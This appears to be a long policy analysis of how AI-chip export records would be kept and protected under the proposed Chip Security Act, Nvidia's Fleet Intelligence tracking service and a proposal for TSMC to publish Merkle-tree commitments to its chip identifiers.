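No one has budgeted for a registry either. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the committee's version would cost BIS $12 million from 2026 to 2031, enough for ten employees. They would write regulations, process license applications, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports for Congress. The estimate does not list keeping a record of chips among their tasks. CNAS's 2023 plan for a registry with random inspections would have cost nearly $12 million every year.

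If Commerce did create the record, the word "current" means that a table showing only the latest user of each chip would satisfy the clause. In such a table, nobody could distinguish the bribed administrator's edit from a clerk's update after a legal sale. Commerce could also keep the earlier entries, but the clause doesn't require it to.

The drafters were themselves unsure what the record was, and the August 2025 draft includes their bracketed note: "What is the record that is required to be maintained?" Just above it, they considered requiring companies to supply only the information Commerce needs for a record of each export or transfer, or perhaps of each license or application.

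The answer would affect how easily anyone could protect the record. A list of exports and transfers would suit an append-only log because its keeper only needs to add dated events. A list of chips and their current users changes with every sale. Commerce could still log each change and derive the current list from the log, but someone would have to choose that design. The June text contains neither the bracketed question nor an answer to it.

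The record would also leave out many chips. The June amendment covers products designed or marketed for data centers. It does not direct Commerce to apply any of its requirements to chips inside the United States, such as those Alan Hao Hsu's company bought in Texas.

### Who has to supply the data

The 2025 texts let Commerce demand information for the record only from companies with an export license or other authorization. These companies know where they sent their chips, but often don't know where the chips went next. Commerce would have had no power under these texts to demand information from a reseller in Malaysia that bought from a license holder but had no authorization of its own.

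The committee widened this group in March 2026. The Congressional Budget Office noted that any company involved in producing, selling or transferring advanced AI chips would have to provide information on request, even if it did not need a license. The office expected the information to be readily available and the cost to stay below $214 million a year, the threshold above which federal law treats a new burden on business as major.

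The June amendment describes the group in more detail. For Meranti's 500 chips, Commerce could ask Nvidia as the designer, TSMC as the manufacturer, the server maker and the distributor as sellers, and the firm that guarded the warehouse. It could probably ask auditors too, under "oversight". The list does not mention the company that uses the chips, though a data center responsible for their physical security would be hard to exclude.

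With so many sources, Commerce could compare the seller's and the buyer's accounts of a sale, but the amendment does not require it to ask both. The amendment also does not state when a company must report a transfer, so Commerce might learn of a sale only by asking about it.

Foreign companies may refuse to comply. The amendment treats any breach as a violation of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main US export-control law, so Commerce could fine a reseller or cut it off from American technology. Those penalties would worry an established distributor but would matter little to a shell company that plans to dissolve after one shipment.

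The drafts of July and August 2025 exempted companies that only fabricate chips for others, such as TSMC, from all of the Act's requirements. The June amendment exempts them only from requirements about chip security mechanisms, the official term for the checks. TSMC would therefore not have to build anything into the chips it makes for Nvidia, but Commerce could still ask it for data.

This change is useful because a manufacturer's count does not depend on what anyone says about later sales. Commerce could compare the count with the sellers' reports to look for missing chips.

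### Company attestations and kill switches

Under the June amendment, an American company or its subsidiary may periodically attest that all of its chips are accounted for, provided that it certifies "continuous and sufficiently secure control" over them and Commerce finds that certification verifiable. For example, an American cloud company with 20,000 chips in Johor might send Commerce a signed statement every three months without its chips ever having to answer a location ping.

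This is a reasonable arrangement for a large company with a reputation to protect. Data centers avoid the inspections and new firmware, and a false statement would expose the company to prosecution. The July 2025 draft had a similar option, but the June text added control over repair and disposal, which would make it harder to pass off diverted chips as destroyed.

The June text also lets Commerce accept attestations from any other entity it considers reliable, which could include a foreign data center. But the condition about continuous control mentions only the American company and its subsidiaries, so it is unclear what a foreign company would have to certify.

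An attestation is also harder to recheck than a chip's signed reply. A statement that all 20,000 chips are accounted for may list no serial numbers. If 500 chips disappear in July and the company attests in October that nothing is missing, an inspector who visits in November can prove the lie only if the October statement still exists in its original form. The amendment does not state how long Commerce or the company must keep old statements.

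It also does not specify how often the "periodic" attestations and audits must happen. Rehman objects that periodic audits could follow a schedule, which would give a company time to move chips or borrow replacements before the auditors arrive. Commerce could solve this by requiring inspections at random or at short notice.

Kill switches, which would let someone disable a chip remotely, have become less likely since the first bills. The May 2025 bills would have required Commerce to study ways "to modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. The drafters had dropped this study by August. The June amendment states that it does not direct Commerce to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functions, such as kill switches or geofencing, which stops a chip from working outside a permitted area.

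The Act itself would not require Nvidia to build in an off switch, which would give buyers some assurance. This is weaker than a ban, since the same passage leaves Commerce's other enforcement powers untouched. The amendment also does not require location checks that would need physical changes to the hardware, so pings would have to work through software or firmware.

### No rule for old entries

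Neither the 2025 texts nor the June amendment requires Commerce to keep past entries of the record for any length of time, to make changes to them detectable, to let an outsider audit them, or to give anyone else a copy. The texts do not address these measures or rule them out.

The June amendment mentions tampering and falsification several times, but only in connection with the chips and the checks on them. Commerce must study how easily someone could manipulate each mechanism and estimate the cost of doing so on a large scale. The amendment requires no such study of the database in which Commerce would store the results.

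The amendment comes closest to mentioning append-only logs in a list of research that Commerce should support "where necessary". The list includes practices for the "traceability and provenance of materials and data" over a product's life. An append-only log would be one way to document provenance, the history of where something came from. But the amendment only suggests this research, which would be due up to two years after the Act becomes law, and it does not require Commerce to use the results.

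General law fills part of the gap. Federal agencies must preserve their records under schedules that the National Archives approves, and export rules require companies to keep their transaction records for five years. The distributor in the Meranti case would still have its March invoice if BIS asked for it. But these rules do not help anyone detect that a record keeper has secretly changed a record.

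The amendment would also apply two provisions of the Export Control Reform Act to the whole chip program. The first, on confidentiality, shields information connected with license applications and investigations from public requests, unless the Secretary decides that releasing it is in the national interest. Congressional committees and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, can still obtain it.

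The second provision exempts export-control decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that normally lets people comment on new rules and challenge an agency in court. The amendment would require Commerce to publish proposed regulations and consult the public before making them final, but it would not restore the ordinary right to sue. If the record wrongly listed a Malaysian company as the last holder of 500 smuggled chips, the company would have few legal ways to make Commerce show how the entry got there.

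### Supporters, industry and outside critics

In *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), the House Foreign Affairs Committee's announcement of its vote, Huizenga said that the bill scales up the best existing security practices and had benefited from the administration's technical help and industry feedback. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House's select committee on China, said the bill would make American chips harder to steal. Neither mentioned the record. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, came closer to doing so in December, when she said that any chip leaving the United States "should be tagged so we can tell what country it goes to".

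Outside supporters have also focused on smuggling. FDD Action's *Action Alert* (2026) urged committee members to vote for the bill as a way to detect and prevent smuggling. The Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act* cited the hair dryers and dummy servers alleged in the Super Micro case. If the allegations are true, they support using signed replies from chips more than they support counting servers. The Act would allow either method.

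The Semiconductor Industry Association doubted that the tracking requirements were feasible. The version the committee approved in March also allowed audits and attestations, so pings would not have been the only way to comply. But Commerce chooses the method and may set different requirements for different regions and companies, so a company that preferred to attest might still have to answer pings.

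Industry has gained time and flexibility since the first bills. Rehman calculates that improved mechanisms might not be required until about four years after the Act becomes law, and assumes that industry pressure lengthened the deadlines. The June text also allows Commerce to waive any requirement that would unduly burden American companies competing with foreign ones, if it shows that its existing export powers have not solved the problem. Commerce would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification.

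### The case for leaving the record to Commerce

Commerce already keeps sensitive export records, including the license files used to decide whether very large sales can go ahead. The department's defenders could fairly ask why a list of chips needs special protection that those files lack.

Legal penalties are one part of their case. Willful violations of the Export Control Reform Act carry penalties of up to 20 years in prison and $1 million in fines. An official who falsifies a government record to obstruct a federal investigation can also face 20 years, and taking a bribe is a separate crime. Meranti would have to find an administrator willing to risk these penalties and trust her to keep quiet.

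A single holder could also keep the record secret more easily, since each additional copy would be another target for spies and competitors. Companies may answer Commerce's questions more fully if they know the information will stay within the department.

The Commerce Department is also subject to oversight by its inspector general, by the GAO, which can examine its files, and by congressional committees, which can demand information that the public cannot see. For example, Faisal's outlet, Paktechstan, reports that the Senate voted to subpoena Howard Lutnick, who became commerce secretary in 2025, if he skipped a December 17 hearing about Nvidia chips in China.

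Congress would have good reason not to write a particular technology into law. Let's Encrypt, for example, has abandoned the original design for certificate logs because of its cost. If a chip registry law had required that design, Congress would have had to amend the law before the registry could make the same change. If Congress leaves the choice of technology open, Commerce can choose an append-only log when it builds the record and replace it when something better comes along.

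This last argument has merit, but Congress could require Commerce to keep the record so that an outside auditor can detect any change to a past entry, and leave engineers to choose the technology.

### The case against a record that one government can edit

A longer prison sentence does little to deter someone who thinks they almost certainly won't be caught, and the bribed administrator could reasonably expect that nobody would notice.

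Oversight has the same weakness. A GAO auditor can check the record against the chips in a sample of data centers, but without an earlier copy or fingerprint of it, she cannot tell whether anyone has changed the old entries.

Political pressure is harder to guard against than bribery, because it may come from the people in charge. The Secretary who keeps the record also decides on export licenses and answers to the president. Nash (2026), in *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties*, reports that documents show the administration approved huge chip sales to Chinese companies, and that federal investigators are looking into whether someone unlawfully rerouted chips. Faisal reports that the White House backed Nvidia's 2025 lobbying to keep the GAIN AI Act out of the defense bill.

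An accurate record could therefore embarrass the officials who control it, though none of this is evidence that anyone has altered an export record. Suppose that, shortly before a congressional hearing, a check finds chips missing from a data center whose owner has political connections in Washington. Someone in the Secretary's office might ask for a "correction". Some corrections are legitimate, since a new internet connection can cause a slow reply. Either way, an append-only log would keep the failed check, followed by a dated entry overriding it, and the committee could ask who added that entry and why.

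The log would also protect honest officials. A Secretary accused of hiding a diversion could use it to show that nobody had altered the entries since a given date.

Foreign governments have less reason than Congress to trust Commerce. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) describes China's reaction in July to the plan to put the three measures into the defense bill. A log would not change China's position, because it objects to the controls themselves. A log could matter more in Malaysia or Singapore, where BIS might ask the authorities to seize chips or prosecute a reseller. If the American record named a Malaysian company, Malaysian authorities would want to confirm that the entry was as old as BIS claimed.

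The same problem limits how well the record could help verify a treaty, as Rehman hopes it could. Even if the record were mandatory, another country would have to trust a list that only the United States could edit, and the list would still omit the chips inside the United States, which a treaty partner would presumably most want to know about.

### What the final rule could add

Commerce could address most of these objections without new legislation or revealing any customer's name by keeping the record as an append-only log, with the GAO as a witness that countersigns the root each week. The GAO works for Congress, so neither a bribed administrator nor the Secretary could order it to sign an altered log.

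An American auditor would still not reassure a foreign government, so Commerce could add a second witness in an allied country that imports many chips, such as Japan. Japan could then prove it if Commerce rewrote old entries, provided that the two witnesses compared roots from time to time.

If the president signs the June wording at the end of December 2026, Commerce would have until late July 2027 to send Congress its study of the possible checks and until late September to publish proposed regulations. It would then have to invite comments on topics including how companies and agencies should share information securely. The final rule would be due by the end of December 2027.

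## Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence and records kept by the vendor

Nvidia has started to track chips without waiting for Congress or the Commerce Department. On November 30, 2026, it said it would require neoclouds (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its software for monitoring GPUs in data centers. Nvidia stores the records itself and signs the reports that its customers show to auditors.

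### From optional tool to requirement

In August 2025 Nvidia rejected calls to build kill switches into exported chips, arguing that hackers could exploit them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). That December it announced a monitoring service that customers could choose to install. Nvidia presented the service mainly as a way to save power and spot failing chips, and said the software could not change how a GPU works. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* questioned whether opt-in software would do much against smugglers.

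The service became generally available in May 2026 and is free. By early November, cloud providers in Southeast Asia had to enroll to become official Nvidia partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. The announcement on November 30 extended the requirement to all neoclouds outside the United States. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia will also keep checking customers' sites after shipment.

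Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs. The Singapore cloud company Megaspeed alone had reportedly imported at least 136,000. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) points out that the announcement gave no start date, no list of covered chips and no consequences for companies that refuse.

The requirement also has a large gap. Hao Global, the company in the Texas smuggling case, was neither foreign nor a cloud provider, so it would not have had to enroll.

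### How a chip enters the record

Suppose Meranti Cloud has 500 Blackwell chips, Nvidia's generation after the H100 and H200, in its Johor data center. Nvidia's technical documents describe roughly this process:

1. Meranti installs an agent, a small monitoring program, on each server and enrolls it with a token from Nvidia. It can also name the zone that the server belongs to, such as "johor-1".
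2. The agent sends serial numbers, software versions, temperatures, errors and other data to Nvidia's cloud service.
3. Once a day, or on request, the agent collects measurements of each GPU's firmware and configuration, signed with a key on the GPU.
4. A separate Nvidia service compares the measurements with the expected values and sends a pass or fail to Fleet Intelligence.
5. Meranti downloads an inventory report, which it can give to an auditor.

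Nvidia says steps 3 and 4 work only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips. The service can monitor an H100 or H200 but cannot obtain a signed attestation from it. For those chips, which made up all of Hao Global's orders, Nvidia has to rely on what the server's software reports.

The items in Nvidia's *Get inventory report* come from different sources and could be wrong for different reasons.

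| Item | Source | How it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Serial numbers | Agent on Meranti's server | Meranti modifies the agent |
| Result of the daily check | Nvidia's attestation service | Nvidia changes the result |
| Zone name | Meranti | Meranti enters a false name |
| City, country and coordinates | Nvidia does not specify the method | Depends on the method |
| Enrollment and removal times | Nvidia's service | Nvidia changes the times |

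The location is the hardest item to assess. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns* cites a Reuters report that the software would estimate location by timing messages between customers' systems and Nvidia's servers, about as precisely as ordinary internet geolocation. But the inventory report contains each server's public internet address. If Nvidia derives the location from that address instead, a smuggler could fake it with a VPN, although a VPN would not defeat properly timed signals.

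The signed measurements in the daily check describe the chip's firmware and configuration, not its location, so a genuine chip could pass in Shenzhen as easily as in Johor.

Voltgrid News also reports CSET's estimate that signal timing is accurate to about 20 miles at best. No location check would detect Meranti renting all 500 chips to a customer in Shenzhen.

### What a customer can delete

In August Meranti sells the chips to a broker. According to Nvidia's *Usage*, Meranti can unenroll each server with a single command, and the agent then stops sending data to Nvidia. The buyer in Shenzhen has no reason to enroll the chips again. Fleet Intelligence would show that they had gone offline, but companies also unenroll machines when they retire them.

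Meranti could then delete the machines from its inventory, but this would leave a trace. According to Nvidia's *List node removal history*, the service records when each machine was removed and whether a user or the system removed it. Removed machines also still appear in inventory reports. This is much better than the ordinary database in the earlier example. However, the removal history shows only automatic removals by default, so an auditor would have to request manual ones too.

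The records may not last long enough for an audit. According to Nvidia's *Settings*, customers choose how long Fleet Intelligence keeps their data, and the default is 365 days. Export rules require five years for transaction records. The page gives no minimum, and it is unclear whether the removal history expires with the other data. If Meranti could shorten the period to 30 days after the sale, an inspector who arrived in October might find nothing. Nvidia could prevent this by setting a five-year minimum for every company it requires to enroll.

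Meranti could also produce a genuine report on only a part of its data center where nothing was missing, because a customer can limit an inventory report to one zone, group of machines or period. The report's documented fields do not include the filters used. An auditor would do better to run the report herself. Nvidia's *Cross-Organizational Data Sharing* describes how a customer can let another organization view its data, which would probably allow this. Nvidia designed the feature to help cloud providers fix their customers' problems and does not mention regulators.

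### What Nvidia can change

Once Meranti has downloaded a signed report, it cannot alter the contents without breaking the signature. Nvidia's *Reports* explains how anyone can check the signature with Nvidia's public key and cosign, a free program. If the check succeeds, Fleet Intelligence produced the file and nobody has changed it since.

However, Nvidia controls both the database and the signing key. If a bribed employee changed the recorded location of Meranti's chips from Shenzhen to Johor, the next report would contain the false location and carry a valid signature, and cosign would print "Verified OK".

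Nvidia says it does not publish report signatures to a public transparency log, an append-only log like those used for website certificates. The command it gives customers therefore makes cosign skip the log check. Nvidia says verification remains sound for its threat model. This is correct if the threat is a customer who alters a report, but the signature gives no protection against someone inside Nvidia who changes the data before it is signed.

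The inventory report also includes Nvidia's verdict on each chip but not the signed measurements that the verdict is based on, so someone who has only the report cannot recheck a passing result.

Outsiders have a partial check on Nvidia because customers can download an old report again after Nvidia replaces its signing key. The service should produce exactly the same file with a new signature. An auditor who had saved Meranti's March report could request it again in October and compare the two. If they differed, she would have two conflicting files signed by Nvidia.

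The difference might still have an innocent cause. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* release notes mention a bug, since fixed, that caused duplicate serial numbers for GB200 chips, so a report from before the fix might not match one from after it. Nvidia also doesn't explain whether removing a machine changes reports on earlier periods.

The auditor would have to keep the old public key as well, because Nvidia provides only the latest one. If a signature check fails, Nvidia advises asking the customer for a fresh copy before concluding that the report is forged. This makes sense after a key change, but the fresh copy would reflect whatever the database contained by then. An auditor who threw away the old file would lose her evidence of any change to the data.

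Nvidia could close much of this gap by adding the hash of each signed report to a public log, without revealing the customer's machines. But this would protect only reports that someone had requested. To protect the daily results in between, Nvidia would have to log those too and have outside witnesses countersign the root.

### What open-source code can show

Nvidia has published the agent's source code. Customers can read it or save a sample of the agent's output to see what the agent would send. This is useful to foreign data center operators who worry about American spying, since their engineers can check that the agent only reads data.

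Nvidia's *Troubleshooting* explains that Nvidia hosts the service that stores the results. Reading the agent's code does not let a customer inspect that database or see what happens to the data afterward. Even if Nvidia also published the service's code, outsiders could not tell whether an administrator had edited an entry by hand.

Open code also makes it easier for a dishonest customer to modify the agent to report false serial numbers. The signed measurements should make this difficult on Blackwell chips, but the H100 has no such protection.

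### What BIS and other outsiders receive

Stanciuc (2026) says in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* that the records supply data for BIS audits. Nvidia recommends signed reports for audits, so BIS would probably receive one from the company under investigation. According to Voltgrid News, the announcement does not specify whether BIS will get any data outside an audit.

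Nvidia's pages on reports, settings and data sharing do not mention any outside party that automatically receives a copy or a fingerprint of the records. Meranti's servers hold some of the data, but Meranti controls those copies. An outside party has a copy only if a customer shares a report and the recipient keeps it.

BIS could become that custodian without new software by asking each neocloud for a complete signed report every month and saving both the file and the public key. If Nvidia later changed its records, they would no longer match the file at BIS, at least for the machines and dates the file covered. BIS could instead ask for only the hashes, but it would then have to request the original file if it found a mismatch. Either way, BIS staff would have to compare old reports with new ones.

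### The seller as record keeper

Nvidia is in some ways the best company to run such a system. It knows which chips it has sold, and its firmware provides the expected values for the daily check. It can compare sales with enrolled machines to look for companies that bought far more chips than they have online.

Nvidia can also act faster than the government. It announced the requirement 11 days after BIS's remote-access rule took effect, whereas a final rule under the Chip Security Act might not come until the end of 2027. Honest customers have their own reason to keep the agent running, because it warns them about failing chips. Lambda, an American cloud company that tested the service early, said it catches both failures and early warning signs.

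Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, a reseller with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if that helped its customers get approval for GPUs. He also worried that the new export rules could end up "vilifying an entire region".

But Nvidia earns its money by selling the chips. If its records showed that Meranti's 500 chips had vanished, Nvidia could lose a customer by reporting it and face questions about its own checks before the sale. Huang's 2025 claim that there was no evidence of diversion also inspires little confidence.

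Martin reports that Huang was in a relationship with a technology executive whose former employer is under US investigation for smuggling GPUs into China. The board reportedly forced him to resign in November, then reinstated him 11 days later. Nvidia announced its new measures the day before he was due to begin three days of hearings in Congress. According to Stanciuc, lawmakers wanted answers about reports that Nvidia's most advanced chips had reached China. Stanciuc also cites Bloomberg's description of the measures as a shift from Nvidia's earlier opposition to tighter controls.

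Nvidia has tried to strengthen its internal oversight, though none of the people involved is independent of the company. On November 17 its board set up a committee on national security and export controls. A new chief compliance officer will report to both Huang and the board, which should make it harder for Huang alone to suppress a warning. But a new vice president for global intelligence and national security, whose team will assess the risks of products and customers, will report to Huang.

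Falsifying the records would be a serious risk for a company under this much scrutiny. It would be easier for Nvidia not to investigate a warning. If 500 chips went offline in August, an employee could accept Meranti's explanation that it had retired them, and nobody would have to edit the records. An append-only log would not force Nvidia to investigate, but it would preserve the date on which the chips disappeared. If BIS later found them in Shenzhen, it could ask what Nvidia had done since August. Nvidia's lawyers might see that as a reason not to keep such a log.

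## A proposal that TSMC publish a commitment to its chip records

The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's, so its production records begin before anyone can sell or smuggle a chip. In *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, Naci Cankaya proposes that TSMC put the identifiers of these chips in a Merkle tree and publish only the root, then publish a new root each time it adds a batch. The identifiers would stay secret, though TSMC could show them to cleared inspectors. Cankaya expects this to cost practically nothing.

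Cankaya worries that insiders who steal TSMC's secrets could also alter its production records to help smugglers. In August 2025, Taiwanese authorities detained three people, including current and former TSMC employees, for allegedly stealing secrets of the company's 2-nanometer process. Investigators found that they had taken more than 1,000 confidential images from TSMC screens. But photographing a screen requires only read access, and Cankaya cites no case of anyone changing TSMC's records.

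If Commerce requested TSMC's list under the Chip Security Act, it could use a root TSMC had published earlier to check whether the list had changed since then.

### An identifier in the silicon

The proposal relies on the electronic chip ID (ECID), a number stored in the chip. A manufacturer cuts each die, the individual piece of silicon in a chip, from a silicon disc called a wafer. The ECID typically gives the production lot, the wafer and the die's position on that wafer. A 2013 engineering standard, IEEE 1149.1, defines the ECID, and Cankaya assumes that TSMC uses either this standard or its own equivalent.

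A test machine writes the number while the die is still part of the wafer, by blowing some of the tiny fuses in a row. A blown fuse stands for 1 and an intact one for 0. To read the number later, an inspector connects a standard adapter to four or five test pins on the circuit board, without opening the chip's package. Nvidia may restrict access to these pins on finished boards because hackers can use them too, so BIS might need Nvidia's help to read the number.

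An identifier stored in a chip's fuses is harder to alter than a serial-number sticker, which a hair dryer can loosen, because a blown fuse cannot be restored. A smuggler could still blow more fuses, changing 0101 to 0111, which might be the position of another real die. The manufacturer can make this detectable by also storing the number of intact fuses, using additional fuses. Blowing more of the original fuses lowers the true number, but the stored number can only go up, so the two no longer match.

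To write any number he liked, the smuggler would have to remove the package and rebuild the fuses with a focused ion beam, a tool that cuts and deposits material on a microscopic scale. Cankaya thinks laboratories could detect such work, although he found no published study showing that they can detect it from residues of the acids used to open a package.

Copying a chip's ECID would be easier than changing it. A dummy server could contain a simple circuit that returns a genuine chip's ECID to anyone who reads the test pins. A secret signing key, like the one a chip uses to answer location pings, is harder to imitate. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes how the chipmaker Infineon uses factory keys to prove to customers that its chips are genuine.

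### Why the date of the commitment matters

Suppose TSMC makes a chip in January 2027 and BIS obtains it from a smuggler in October 2028. TSMC's archive shows that it made the chip for Nvidia, but the smuggler's lawyer argues that TSMC invented the entry under American pressure. If TSMC publishes its first root that October, the root proves only that the list existed by then. If TSMC had published the root in January 2027, a forger would have had to know 21 months in advance which chip would matter.

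Cankaya's main argument for acting soon is that a commitment published after a dispute has begun cannot dispel the suspicion that someone had already pressured or compromised TSMC.

The existing archive would get less protection than future entries, because a root published today cannot show whether someone edited the 2024 entries last year.

### Guessable identifiers and random salts

Hashing an ECID may not hide it, because there are few possible ECIDs to try. If TSMC makes a chip in 1,000 lots of 25 wafers, with 60 dies on each wafer, there are 1,000 × 25 × 60 = 1.5 million possible ECIDs, and a laptop can hash them all in about a second.

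Someone who has only the root cannot test a guess about a single chip. But an inclusion proof contains the hash of the neighboring entry, so someone who receives a proof for one chip can hash the 1.5 million candidates for that neighbor until one matches.

The proof's higher hashes could reveal more. If TSMC lists only working dies, in order of their position on the wafer, a hash covering eight dies from a known wafer has at most about 2.6 billion possible contents, the number of ways to choose eight dies out of 60. A single GPU could test them all within a minute. Gaps in the list would show which dies had failed, and the share of dies that work is one of a chip manufacturer's most closely guarded secrets.

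*Reward-based Blockchain Infrastructure for 3D IC Supply Chain Provenance* (2024) recommends storing the hash of a chip's ID on a blockchain instead of the ID itself. For a guessable ID, a hash provides little secrecy unless the manufacturer adds a salt, a random value that it hashes along with the ID:

H = SHA-256(0 ‖ salt ‖ ECID)

With a random 32-byte salt, an attacker who guessed the right ECID would still have to try up to 2²⁵⁶ salts to confirm it. To prove that a chip is in the tree, TSMC gives the inspector the chip's ECID and salt and the neighboring hashes. TSMC cannot later claim that the entry was for another chip, because that would require a hash collision.

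Each entry needs its own salt. If TSMC used one salt for the whole tree, the first inspector to learn it could start guessing the other entries. Salts for ten million chips would take only 320 megabytes, but TSMC would have to protect them from deletion as well as theft. An insider who destroyed 500 salts would leave 500 entries that nobody could match to a chip. TSMC could guard against this by giving Nvidia the salts for Nvidia's chips on delivery.

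### What the size of the tree reveals

Salts hide the identifiers but not how many there are. Cankaya would keep the batch sizes secret, but a standard log publishes the number of entries with every signed root. If the number rose from 2,000,000 to 2,030,000 in a week, competitors would learn that TSMC had added 30,000 dies, which is at least 500 wafers' worth. Even if the totals weren't published, an inclusion proof of 21 hashes for an early entry would show that the tree had between 1,048,577 and 2,097,152 entries.

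TSMC could publish a root only once a quarter to hide weekly changes in production. But an insider would then have up to three months to edit an entry before the next root made later edits detectable.

Padding would avoid this delay. Every Monday TSMC could add exactly 50,000 entries. In a week with 30,000 chips, the other 20,000 entries would contain only the word "padding" and a salt. Outsiders could not tell which entries were chips. A cleared inspector would have to see the contents of all 50,000, since otherwise TSMC could hide a chip by calling its entry padding. TSMC would also have to set the weekly total well above its normal output, because a sudden increase in the total would reveal that production had exceeded the old one.

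### What the root would catch

The table assumes that TSMC has published a root and that an inspector can see the full list behind it.

| What happens | Would the root expose it? |
|---|---|
| A TSMC employee deletes 500 chips from the archive after publication | Yes, the remaining entries no longer produce the root |
| The employee deletes them before publication | No |
| A bribed administrator deletes 500 chips from a government registry | Yes, if someone compares the registry with TSMC's list |
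| The administrator changes the holder from Meranti Cloud to Kestrel Trading | No, TSMC's list does not contain holders |
| Meranti's broker ships the chips to Shenzhen | No |

To compare TSMC's list with a registry, someone would have to keep a table matching dies to finished products, and that table would need protection too. A B200 contains two large dies, so 500 B200s would appear in TSMC's tree as 1,000 dies, while a registry would probably list them under Nvidia's serial numbers. TSMC's list would also omit AI chips from other manufacturers, such as China's SMIC.

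It is also unclear whether TSMC has a complete list. Cankaya writes that it "most definitely" has an archive of recent chips, but he infers this from industry practice and cites no statement from TSMC. The inference is reasonable because a manufacturer needs such records to trace defects. But companies like Nvidia rely on separate firms to assemble and test their chips. If one of those firms blew the fuses, it might hold part of the record.

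The larger weakness is that TSMC alone would write the entries. Cankaya calls the possibility of a fraudulent first list contrived, because someone would have had to make secret chips before governments had much reason to want them, and pressure TSMC into leaving them out without any whistleblower noticing. This is a fair answer for past chips but less convincing for future batches, because an international agreement limiting AI would give governments a reason to want secret chips.

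Nvidia could compare its entries with the dies it paid for, which would expose most careless omissions but not a secret order that Nvidia had agreed to hide. Sastry and colleagues suggested checking the factory's materials and equipment to find "ghost chips". Those checks would be a better test because they do not depend on either company's records.

### What witnesses would add

If TSMC posted its roots only on its own website, it could replace an old one and hope that nobody had saved the original. It could also give American and Chinese inspectors different roots. Witnesses would prevent both. They would never see an ECID, but they would need the number of entries to check each consistency proof, which is another reason for padding.

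Cankaya wants a record that neither the United States nor China has to trust the other to keep, so TSMC could have one witness in each country and require both to sign every root. Either country could then hold up the log by refusing to sign, so TSMC might add several private witnesses and require signatures from only a large majority of the witnesses. As a listed company, TSMC could also publish each root in its regular financial filings, and banks and news agencies keep copies of those.

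### Signed handoffs along the supply chain

Cankaya distinguishes between knowing how much of the world's computing power has been tracked and knowing which chips are missing and who last had them. TSMC's list would give a total for the first comparison. For the second, he cites Zhang and Guin's *End-to-End Traceability of ICs in Component Supply Chain for Fighting Against Recycling* (2020), which he describes as a system in which each company signs the ECID when it hands over a chip. For chip 0417, a simplified version might work like this:

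1. TSMC signs a statement with the chip's ECID, the date and the name of the server maker that will receive it.
2. The server maker signs a receipt. When it sells the chip to a distributor, it signs a new statement that includes the hash of TSMC's.
3. The distributor signs a receipt, and on March 3 signs a statement passing the chip to Meranti Cloud.
4. Meranti signs a receipt, which the distributor keeps.

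The bribed administrator could no longer replace Meranti with Kestrel Trading by editing one field, because she does not have the distributor's private key. She could delete the last handoff, which would make the distributor look like the current holder, but the distributor would then have a strong reason to produce Meranti's receipt.

Meranti could still sign a false statement that it had passed the chip to Kestrel on March 4, and an accomplice could sign the receipt. The signatures would be valid, because a signature does not prove when it was made. If the companies also had to add each handoff to an append-only log, the backdated handoff would be missing from the tree that the March root commits to.

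*Blockchain-based Framework for Securing Integrated Circuits in the Supply Chain* (Dixon, Cui and Guin) also requires the receiver to confirm each transfer, which prevents a seller from assigning a chip to the wrong company by mistake or on purpose. The system does not register chips from brokers who are not members.

Researchers developed these systems mainly to catch counterfeits. *Robust Solutions for Enabling Trust in Digital Circuits* (Zhang, 2022) focuses on used chips cleaned up and sold as new, which reportedly account for almost 80 percent of counterfeit incidents. In Zhang's design, a small radio tag (RFID) on the package lets companies check a chip with a commercial reader. The final buyer verifies the signatures from all earlier stages, then measures the chip's frequency. A mismatch with the manufacturer's stored value indicates earlier use.

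A tag on the package is easier to move than a number in the silicon. Heikamp, Pan and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Systematic Security Analysis for Path-based Traceability Systems in RFID-Enabled Supply Chains* that a counterfeiter may replace a fake product's history with that of an authentic one. The sticker swapping alleged in the Super Micro case was a cruder version of this.

Smuggling also differs from counterfeiting in that the buyer may not want the check to work. A carmaker that buys a recycled chip has been cheated and would like to know, but a data center in Shenzhen that buys a smuggled H200 knows the chip is genuine and may not care how it got there. Scott Best of the chip-technology company Rambus told Semiconductor Engineering that people who divert chips are happy to use them in a private data center without traceability.

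The missing handoff would still help investigators. If BIS obtained chip 0417 in Shenzhen and read its ECID, the last valid receipt would name Meranti, and Meranti would have to explain how it lost the chip. Without access to the chip, BIS would see only that Meranti had not reported a sale.

### What NIST and SEMI specify

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, has published a framework for tracing manufactured products that comes close to signed handoffs. *Supply Chain Traceability* (Pease, Wallace and colleagues, July 2025 draft) defines five kinds of record: make, assemble, ship, receive and employ. TSMC would write a make record for chip 0417, the server maker an assemble record, and Meranti an employ record when it installed the server in Johor.

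Each record links to the records before it and includes their hashes. If the distributor later changed the name on its ship record, the record would no longer match the hash in Meranti's receive record. Meranti's employ record is the last in the chain, so no later record contains its hash. Although the draft calls the chain immutable, whoever stores this last record could change it without detection unless an outsider had saved a copy or the hash.

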